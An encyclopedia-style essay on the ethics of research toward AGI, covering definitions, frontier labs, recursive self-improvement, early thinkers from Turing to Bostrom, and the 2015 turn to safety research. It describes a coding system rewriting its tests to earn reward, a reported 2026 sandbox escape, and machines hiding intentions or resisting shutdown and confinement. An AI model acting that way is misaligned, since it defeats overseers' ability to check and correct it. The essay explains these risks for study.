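# The Ethics of Research Aiming at Artificial General Intelligence

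## What is research aiming at AGI, and why does it raise ethical questions?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms people in nearly every intellectual domain. Several companies are openly trying to build AGI, and some now plan for superintelligence as well. Their research raises ethical questions because its results would affect people who have no part in it. AGI could help cure diseases but also put many people out of work, and some researchers fear that people would lose control of it.

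The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research began, already wanted machines that use language, form abstractions and improve themselves, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology and business outlet, traces the term AGI to the physicist Mark Gubrud, who used it in a 1997 paper that almost nobody noticed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it again a few years afterwards for a group of researchers who needed a book title. By then people called chess programs and spam filters "AI", and the group wanted a word for machines with general ability.

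### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this with ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, taken from a model of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10%, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both models are old now, but GPT-5's results still illustrate the method. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things.

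The two definitions can classify the same system differently. A system that does most paid work better than people do, but forgets everything it learns on the job, would be an AGI under OpenAI's Charter but could score at most 90% on the test of Hendrycks and colleagues. A system with only the abilities of an educated adult would score 100%, yet it would not outperform accountants at accounting or surgeons at surgery, because most educated adults cannot do those jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, since they set out to measure the human level and leave economic value to others. The Charter also requires autonomy, whereas *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the educated-adult definition leaves open whether a system that performs only when prompted can qualify.

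Other definitions add to the confusion. OpenAI has used a second one, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", in *Our vision for the future of AGI*. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, speaks of a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this definition leaves out physical tasks such as walking, and that human cognition is not really general. It proposes instead measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

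In September 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that it had arrived. Neither named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes, and no generally accepted test exists. Scores on a single test can also vary with the setup. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. The organisation that runs the test warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. How long Astra can work on its own also depends on how reliable it has to be. According to Huxiu, it could work for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate,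 but for about 70 minutes at 80%.

For some years, money depended on what counted as AGI. Under a contract with OpenAI, Microsoft was to keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until an expert panel verified that AGI had been achieved or through 2030, whichever came first. Willison (2026) traces the clause's revisions up to April 2026, when the companies replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates.

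Part of the confusion about AGI comes from conflating how broad a system is with how good it is. Musser treats these as separate dimensions in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, were general but not very good. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues on this basis that AGI arrived with those early models, and that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence. The AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", and that researchers like him always expected machines to pass it.

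Most of the ethical arguments do not depend on exactly how AGI is defined, because they concern machines roughly as capable as people, or much more capable. The definition does matter when someone draws a moral conclusion from the claim that AGI is here or far off. It also affects which consequences need to be considered. A machine that outperforms people at most paid work puts livelihoods at stake by definition, while a machine that matches an educated adult might be too slow or too expensive to replace anyone.

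### Who is trying to build it, and how far they have come

OpenAI's Charter commits the company to "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI". Its chief executive restated the goal in April 2026 in *Our principles*, writing that he wants to put "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible (Altman, 2026). Google DeepMind's founders include Hassabis and Legg. According to Huxiu, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ties its idea of AGI to speeding up research. Chinese developers are catching up quickly. These companies are frontier labs, which train the most capable models. A smaller academic community, with its own society, conference and journal, has pursued AGI for two decades. Plenty of AI research, such as training a program to spot tumours in scans, does not aim at AGI, and the questions here mostly don't apply to it.

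In late 2026, AI does some work at the level of the best humans, especially where a computer can check the answer. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. AI is weaker where success takes judgment. When the evaluation nonprofit METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

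### Alignment, existential risk and recursive self-improvement

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend or value. Suppose a company wants code that works, so it trains a programming system by rewarding it whenever its code passes a set of tests. The system can also earn the reward by rewriting the tests so that anything passes. If it learns to do that, it is capable but misaligned.

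An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Altman mentions models that make it easier to create a new pathogen. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be terrible, but humanity could recover from it. One that killed everybody would be an existential catastrophe. So would a future in which everyone survives but people permanently lose the power to decide what happens to them. Many who write about superintelligence worry about this last outcome.

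Recursive self-improvement is a repeating cycle in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. One small part of such research is making training scripts run faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. If a company uses the hours it saves to build the next model, and that model saves still more hours, the improvement becomes self-reinforcing.

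AI may have begun to speed up its own development. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

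People are still involved in AI research. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, use "recursive self-improvement" more strictly, for the point at which an AI can train a more powerful successor on its own. METR (2026), which tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, thought it unlikely, though with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Such an extrapolation is a weak guide, but the possibility that superintelligence could soon follow AGI explains why people who disagree about AGI often argue about superintelligence too.

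### Three kinds of question

People who ask whether AGI research is ethical may be asking whether its aim is permissible, whether researchers conduct it properly, or whether people use its products well. The answers can differ for the same project, such as a company training a model much stronger than any it has built before.

OpenAI was doing roughly this in September 2026 when an AI agent escaped from its sandbox, the closed-off computer environment meant to contain it during training. The company paused the training and testing of its most capable models, at what it called "a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The escape raises questions about the company's conduct, such as how well it had built the sandbox and whether it stopped soon enough and for long enough. Someone who supports the goal of superintelligence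 can still object to poor containment. Conduct also includes how labs treat the people whose labour they rely on, which is a separate matter from security. Pistilli (2022), in *What lies behind AGI*, draws attention to the crowdworkers who label training data, often for poor pay and without benefits or protections.

Even if the sandbox holds and the pay is fair, whether anyone should try to build such a model remains an open question. A person who rejects the aim altogether would reject even a carefully run project. Two months after the pause, OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, addressed the aim directly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Labs would have to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold.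 Altman and Brockman would rather never have superintelligence than lose control of the future to it, and they leave it to society to decide how far it should exceed human intelligence. As Constantin observes, they do not say where the first limit should lie or who would check.

Questions about use arise once the model exists. It can be used by people who had no part in training it, such as a chemist looking for a drug or a fraudster writing convincing letters. Even if a company has a worthy aim and runs its research impeccably, a government might buy the model to spy on its citizens. Conversely, a model trained recklessly might do only good, but that would be luck and would not excuse the recklessness.

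The three kinds of question affect one another. If a developer can foresee that people will seriously misuse a model, that counts against building it. Pistilli adds that the purpose of AGI is still unclear, which makes it hard to evaluate the technology morally at all. When a company uses its model to help develop the model's successor, using the product and conducting the research become the same activity, so a mistake in one is also a mistake in the other.

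### Some moral vocabulary

A hypothetical drug can illustrate four ideas that recur in the arguments about AGI. The drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 10% chance of killing 5,000.

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the drug, this is 900 lives saved minus 500 lost, a gain of 400, so a person who goes by expected value alone would approve it.

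A person guided by precaution avoids actions that might do grave or irreversible harm, even without proof that the harm will happen. Such a person might refuse the drug until further trials had brought the 10% down. Altman appeals to the same idea when he promises to err on the side of caution under uncertainty and to relax constraints as evidence comes in.

Consent is the free and informed agreement of the people who bear a risk. It can change whether a risk is acceptable, even when the likelihood and severity of harm stay the same. For example, it may be acceptable to give a risky drug to volunteers who understand the odds, but not to put it in the water supply.

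A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. The people who take the drug are moral patients, and on most views so are the mice in the laboratory, because they can suffer. The flasks are not. A moral agent is someone who can answer for what they do, so a newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. People disagree about whether a machine could be either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the moral status of intelligent machines among the issues for the 2040s and after.

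## How did philosophers and AI researchers frame the concerns before 2015?

Many of the arguments about AGI research are older than the term "AGI". Mathematicians and computer scientists began making them around 1950, usually in lectures or short essays alongside their other work. Philosophers who wrote about AI mostly argued about whether a machine could think at all. They didn't discuss at length whether people should build machines that think better than people do until after 2000, and then only a few did.

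*AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, begins in 1863 with the English writer Samuel Butler. Butler thought humans were creating their own successors, which would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", and he urged people to destroy every machine.

### Turing and Wiener on losing control

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he assumed that machines could think and considered what would happen if people built them. He predicted that intellectuals would object for fear of losing their jobs. He also predicted that the machines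 would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He concluded that people should therefore "expect the machines to take control" at some stage.

Turing gave no reason why the machines would use their control badly, and he did not say that people should avoid building them. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another warning from the same year, in which Turing imagined people keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled." He was troubled there by humanity's loss of standing, which would happen even if the machines did no harm.

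Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), explained how control of machines might fail. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949 he warned that any independence people give a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes" (quoted in Vice). He made his fullest argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960).

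Wiener argued that machines can find strategies their makers did not foresee, contrary to the belief that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in. His example was a checkers program that gave numerical weights to things like the value and mobility of the pieces, then used the record of past games to adjust the weights to fit those that ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. A machine may also finish its task before people understand what it is doing. An off switch does not solve this, because people also have to know when to use it. Wiener compared people who lack this knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his body.

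The other half of Wiener's argument concerns the instructions people give machines. He retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. Similarly, a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner, who might learn six months too late that he should have stopped production. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

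He had nuclear war in mind. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, so the training would have to use war games. If the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win under those rules and destroy the country. Sungook Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, describes why this seemed urgent. Bombers took two or three hours to reach the point of no return, but a president would have to decide within minutes whether to fire missiles, which nobody could call back.

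Wiener also compared machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and completely obedient, but Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. The worry here is disobedience, whereas the bottle factory does exactly what its owner asked.

The essay ends by discussing research itself. Wiener wrote that a scientist sees only a small part of a process that takes generations, and he rejected the "naive assumption" that the faster people put new powers to use, the better. He asked scientists to imagine where their work might lead, but he did not ask them to stop. Others thought stopping was impossible. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a magazine feature that included an interview with Wiener, the computer scientist Robert Fano compared it to keeping a river from the sea. He said people can build dams to control the flow, but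 the river will swamp them if they try to stop it altogether.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, disagreed with Wiener about what it showed. He published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960, which Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces in part. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote. He argued that a machine has no will and, unless it malfunctions, puts out only what people have put in. In his view, any intentions it appears to have are either the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

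This is a good answer to the comparison with slaves, since a machine without a will cannot rebel. It is a much weaker answer to the bottle factory example, since the factory can ruin its owner without having a will. Samuel's own program illustrates this weakness, because it beat him even though he wrote every rule by which it learned to play.

Samuel did not change his mind. In comments on one of Wiener's older papers, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later views as an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and his fears as "largely unjustified". Yet Samuel expected computers to take over many more human tasks, so he was not assuming that machines would stay weak. He also endorsed Wiener's 1952 statement that the danger in machines is that of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Giving a machine the wrong purpose is surely one of those stupidities,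 so the two men may have disagreed less than Samuel thought.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing to break German codes during the Second World War, argued that machines could surpass people very suddenly. He wrote in 1959 that once a machine could design a better one, an "explosion" would follow. He thought this might lead to utopia or to human extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

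*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes one way to reach artificial general intelligence. Researchers would first build a machine with no more potential than a small lizard. Matching a human baby would cost far more, and matching a baby Newton only a little more than that. They would educate the machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Medicine would then make major advances every month. The machines would also cause overpopulation and unemployment, and Good expected them to advise people on how to deal with both. He wanted there to be only one such machine in the end, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

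Good's best-known version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*).

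The word "unquestionably" depends on an unstated assumption that the difficulty of finding each improvement won't grow faster than the machines' intelligence. If it does, progress will slow down instead of exploding. The proviso is also circular, because people would rely on the machine to tell them how to control it, but they could trust its answer only if it was already under control.

According to Gizmodo, people who quote the passage almost always leave out the proviso. They also leave out the paper's first sentence, in which Good argued for the research, writing that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

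Good took control more seriously in his later remarks, which lukeprog collects. In 1970 he explained why people might be unable to switch off an ultraintelligent machine. It could recommend who should operate it, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Good therefore wanted people to watch the machine's motivation, as they should watch that of politicians. He also proposed an association to study the subject, because the repercussions would be so large that even a small chance of ultraintelligence arriving soon would matter. In 1982 he considered building the machine first and then asking it to solve the problems of ethics. Wiener's argument counts against that plan, since a machine with the wrong purpose could do damage before anyone read its answers.

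Other writers on the timeline anticipated later arguments about competition and delay. Cade argued in 1966 that rivalry between nations would push them to build superhuman machines, and that a government would get poor advice if it restricted its machine's information but surrender control of the country if it didn't. The roboticist Hans Moravec accepted in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but thought people had very little choice, because sooner or later a virus or an asteroid would destroy a culture that had not become capable enough to deal with it.

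In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He also did not think confinement would work, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than its captors would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that also set it free.

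### What computers can do and what they ought to do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected to giving computers certain human tasks, an objection that would hold even if machines never got out of control. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's typed statements back into questions. When his secretary tried it in 1966, she soon asked him to leave the room, according to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*. Ten years later he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan described the book's subject as the immorality of using computers for "tasks that ought to be done only by humans".

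John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", took the book to say that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum rejected this reading in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976). He saw no way to put a bound on how intelligent a computer could become. But he argued that its intelligence would always be alien to ours in some human affairs, because it would not grow up as a human being does. He also held that people should not give computers certain tasks, however well computers might seem to perform them.

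Weizenbaum's main example was psychotherapy. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with a program that cured people. Weizenbaum pointed out that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but harms the patient. He feared that people who confided in a machine would learn to see themselves as objects, and that the practice would spread an idea of what it means to be human that would do far too much harm to culture.

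Weizenbaum objected to some kinds of research as well as to some uses of computers. *A Computer and Its Man*, a RAND review of his book, says that one of the book's aims is to show that "certain kinds of research" ought not to be done. One of his targets was a military-funded speech recognition project. He wrote that its chief sponsor saw it as a long step towards an automated battlefield, and he expected governments to use the results for eavesdropping.

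In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (McCarthy, 1976), McCarthy disputed the claim that a computer's different experience must make its understanding alien. He noted that people who grow up deaf and blind can develop views of the world much like everyone else's. He added that a lobotomy that destroys essential parts of someone's personality does not cure them. By the same reasoning, therapy with a machine would have failed if it damaged patients' view of themselves.

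McCarthy was more worried that Weizenbaum, by calling some research obscene, was helping people who wanted the power to approve or forbid scientific work. He asked for a definition of obscenity and wondered how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not being guilty of it. He also pressed Weizenbaum on recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from different organisms. As McCarthy understood it, biologists in that field worried only that something infectious might escape from the laboratory.

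McCarthy's reply on psychotherapy addresses harm to patients, which careful trials might detect. It does not address harm to everyone else's idea of a human being, which no trial on patients would measure. Weizenbaum offered little evidence for this second harm, though, and presented it as a belief with which others might disagree. Whoever was right about therapy, anyone who thinks some research should not happen still has to answer McCarthy's question about who has the authority to stop it.

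### Whether machines could think

Meanwhile, philosophers mostly argued about what AI could achieve. From the mid-1960s, Hubert Dreyfus maintained that human skill depends on having a body and on familiarity with the situation, and that programmers could not capture it in explicit rules. In his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows instructions for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. The people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, though he understands none of the symbols. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

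In academic philosophy, this debate largely crowded out the ethics of building such machines. Good found it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Decades later, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* still called the ethics of AI "a very young field within applied ethics". There were exceptions, such as Michael LaChat, who asked in 1986 whether it would be moral to try to create an artificial person.

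The ethics was less marginal among AI researchers and the public. Wiener published in a leading scientific journal, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces the headline of a newspaper report on his views, "Machines That Think Held Evil". Weizenbaum's book drew long replies from prominent colleagues. Interest may have faded partly because AI was doing badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the term "AI" was in disrepute from about 1975 to 1995.

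The two philosophers' arguments also bear on the ethics differently. If Dreyfus was right that AI could not match human skill, nobody needed to fear that the methods he criticised would produce a machine that surpassed it. Searle's argument does not remove that fear, because a machine can do harm without understanding, as Wiener's factory can bankrupt its owner without understanding what a bottle is. Good had made a similar point in 1962. He answered the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain by observing that homing missiles behave as if they had motives.

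Much of the ethical writing, including Turing's, warned that people may lose control if machines come to think. Framing the danger as conditional was reasonable while nobody knew how to build a thinking machine. But as Good argued in 1970, a conditional danger can still deserve attention if it is bad enough and the condition has some chance of being met.

### Joy, Bostrom and the AAAI panel

In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for people to give up some research in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics altogether. His *Wired* article, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, argued that the products of these fields, unlike nuclear weapons, might copy themselves and could be misused by small groups without rare materials or large factories. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge as well as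 the technologies that come from it. He cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. Joy was prepared to restrict work across whole fields, which went further than Weizenbaum's condemnation of particular projects.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, came close to the opposite conclusion in 2003. His paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The example resembles Wiener's bottle factory, except that the owner can no longer close it. Bostrom nevertheless thought that people should develop superintelligence as soon as they could do so with great care, because it might protect them from other existential risks, such as weapons made with nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people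 would have to survive the risks of both technologies. This reasoning resembles Moravec's. But if extra years of preparation would make superintelligence much safer, waiting could reduce the total risk even though the other dangers remained.

Bostrom's paperclip machine endangers people without hating them. The Singularity Institute, a small research organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000, took this view of AI in general. It dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction and argued that the danger came from indifference, because an AI might divert scarce resources that people need to survive.

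In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of AI researchers to consider the subject. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. Its members were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control, but they recommended more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex AI systems. They also discussed nearer-term problems, such as criminal uses of AI. The panel's scepticism is evidence of what leading researchers believed at the time, and early surveys of experts soon began to measure such beliefs. But it was a collective judgement, and nobody had yet examined Good's argument premise by premise.

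### The arguments become academic philosophy

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers divided the argument for an intelligence explosion into three steps: people will build human-level AI; this will lead to AI more intelligent than any human; and that will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only if nothing, such as a disaster or a decision to stop, prevents it. Chalmers also stated an assumption that I. J. Good had left out, which is that the explosion can continue only if a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

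Chalmers then asked whether a superintelligence would be good. If Immanuel Kant was right that reason itself leads to morality, a very rational machine might behave morally without being designed to. If David Hume was right that reason does not settle what to want, making a machine more intelligent would not necessarily make it moral. Chalmers suggested first developing AI inside a sealed virtual world and studying it there. He admitted that the seal could not be perfect, because observing the world would let information out. He also remarked that academics had paid surprisingly little attention to the whole subject.

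*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote for a Cambridge handbook on AI, begins with a bank that uses an algorithm to assess mortgage applications. The bank has hidden the applicants' race from the algorithm, yet approvals of black applicants keep falling. An auditor might find that a simple algorithm relies on addresses in poor districts, but with a complicated neural network the cause could be nearly impossible to discover. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore want such systems to be open to inspection, predictable, and hard to manipulate, and they want it to be clear who takes the blame when a system fails.

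AGI creates a further problem, because it would act in situations that nobody planned for. A toaster's designer only has to think about bread and heat. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not list good moves in advance or predict which ones it would make, but they could justifiably believe that its moves would tend to lead to a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that to make an AGI safe, people would have to verify what it is trying to do, since they could not check its behaviour in every situation.

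The Deep Blue example makes this sound easier than it is, because the rules of chess define a win exactly, while nobody has an equally exact definition of a good outcome for humanity. Wiener had already drawn a more worrying lesson from a game-playing program, and the chapter does not solve his problem of how to state a machine's purpose, though it does change what engineers would have to prove. The chapter also discusses the machines' own interests and argues that whether a mind runs on silicon or neurons should make no moral difference if everything else about it is the same.

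Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought most of these ideas together. Its central claim about motives, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. Bostrom added that very different goals give a machine some of the same reasons for action. Whether its goal is to make paperclips or cure cancer, it will do better if it keeps running and acquires resources. It may also behave well while it is weak, because misbehaviour would get it shut down, and act against people once they can no longer stop it. Good behaviour in tests would therefore be weak evidence that the machine is safe.

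Few of these ideas were entirely new. lukeprog finds the last one in a 1977 novel, in which a computer program fakes its own death to grow in secret. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes Bostrom's contribution as applying the rigour of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic thought. This rigour mattered because people who dismissed the danger tended to move from one hope to another. One hope was that people could switch the machine off, and the reply was that it would have reasons to prevent this. Another was that a wise machine would be kind, which the orthogonality thesis challenged. But the thesis concerns which kinds of mind are possible, not which kinds researchers are likely to produce, so it cannot show by itself that a catastrophe is probable. The New Yorker also partly credits the success of Bostrom's book to its timing,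 since AI had recently made striking advances.

### What was missing

Few of the ideas in the later arguments about losing control of AI were new in 2014. After compiling his timeline, lukeprog commented that he had found no good ideas in the old literature that he did not already know. But he chose the entries with later ideas in mind, so the list resembles them, and it stops at 1993.

The early writers had very little evidence from actual machines. Wiener could point to a checkers program, but he had to use fables and an imaginary factory to show what happens when a machine pursues the wrong purpose. Bostrom's paperclip example was also imaginary. No one had a tested method for giving a general machine the right goals, either. Wiener told people to be sure of the machine's purpose and Good told them to watch its motivation, but neither explained how.

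They also tended to imagine governments as the builders. Good pictured the first two machines in America and Russia, and Cade wrote of nations. They hardly considered that a private company might set out to build AGI and sell access to it along the way, although Weizenbaum did ask who was paying for AI research and why. Proposals for oversight were correspondingly limited. Good's association was meant to discuss safeguards, and it was not until the 2010s that Roman Yampolskiy suggested review boards for AGI research like those that vet medical experiments.

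Consent is the most striking omission. Moravec and Bostrom compared the dangers of building superintelligence with the dangers of going without it, as if humanity were one person choosing between two risks. Neither gave much attention to the fact that a small group would make the choice and everyone else would share the losses.

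## How has the framing changed since 2015?

Before 2015, most people who wrote about the ethics of thinking machines asked what would happen if somebody built one. In 2015, AI researchers began to treat the danger from such machines as a research problem they could get grants to work on, and a new laboratory, OpenAI, set out to steer the technology by developing it. Over the next few years, "AI ethics" grew into an active field concerned mostly with harms from systems already in use. Some of its members came to see talk of AGI as a distraction from those harms.

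### From a conditional worry to a research programme

From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, hosted about 80 AI researchers, business leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics in Puerto Rico. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on jobs, on legal liability for machines such as self-driving cars, and on how and when people might create human-level AI. Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk spoke at another session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the panel.

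The organisers included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz, who had convened the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. So some of the people most likely to build human-level AI were now helping to set the agenda for discussing its dangers. According to Futurism's *What is AI?*, most of the AI researchers at the meeting guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060.

The meeting produced an open letter. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) dates it to 11 January, when it had just over 70 signatures. More than 11,000 people eventually signed. The letter, printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called for more research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". It mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not superintelligence or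 extinction. The wording was mild enough for people with very different views to sign. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, who later disagreed in public about whether AI threatens human existence.

The case for acting no longer depended on knowing when AGI would arrive. According to Futurism, the reasoning was that the necessary safety research might take decades, so it was prudent to start at once. In 1970, I. J. Good could suggest little for researchers to do about the danger except form an association, but by 2015 they had a list of research topics and a willing funder.

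Musk gave the institute $10 million for grants. Conn (2015) reports that it received nearly 300 applications and chose 37 teams to share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $1,186,000 towards the programme. Kumar (2015) describes some of the projects. Three teams would develop ways for AI to learn what people want by observing what they do. Another would study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and others would work on machines that explain their decisions, on the economic effects of AI and on human control of weapons. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist and then president of the AAAI, received money to study how a system can behave cautiously in situations its designers did not anticipate, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky had raised as a philosophical problem.

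The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, complained that the story of the *Terminator* films "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". Eight years later, critics made much the same complaint about an open letter from the institute.

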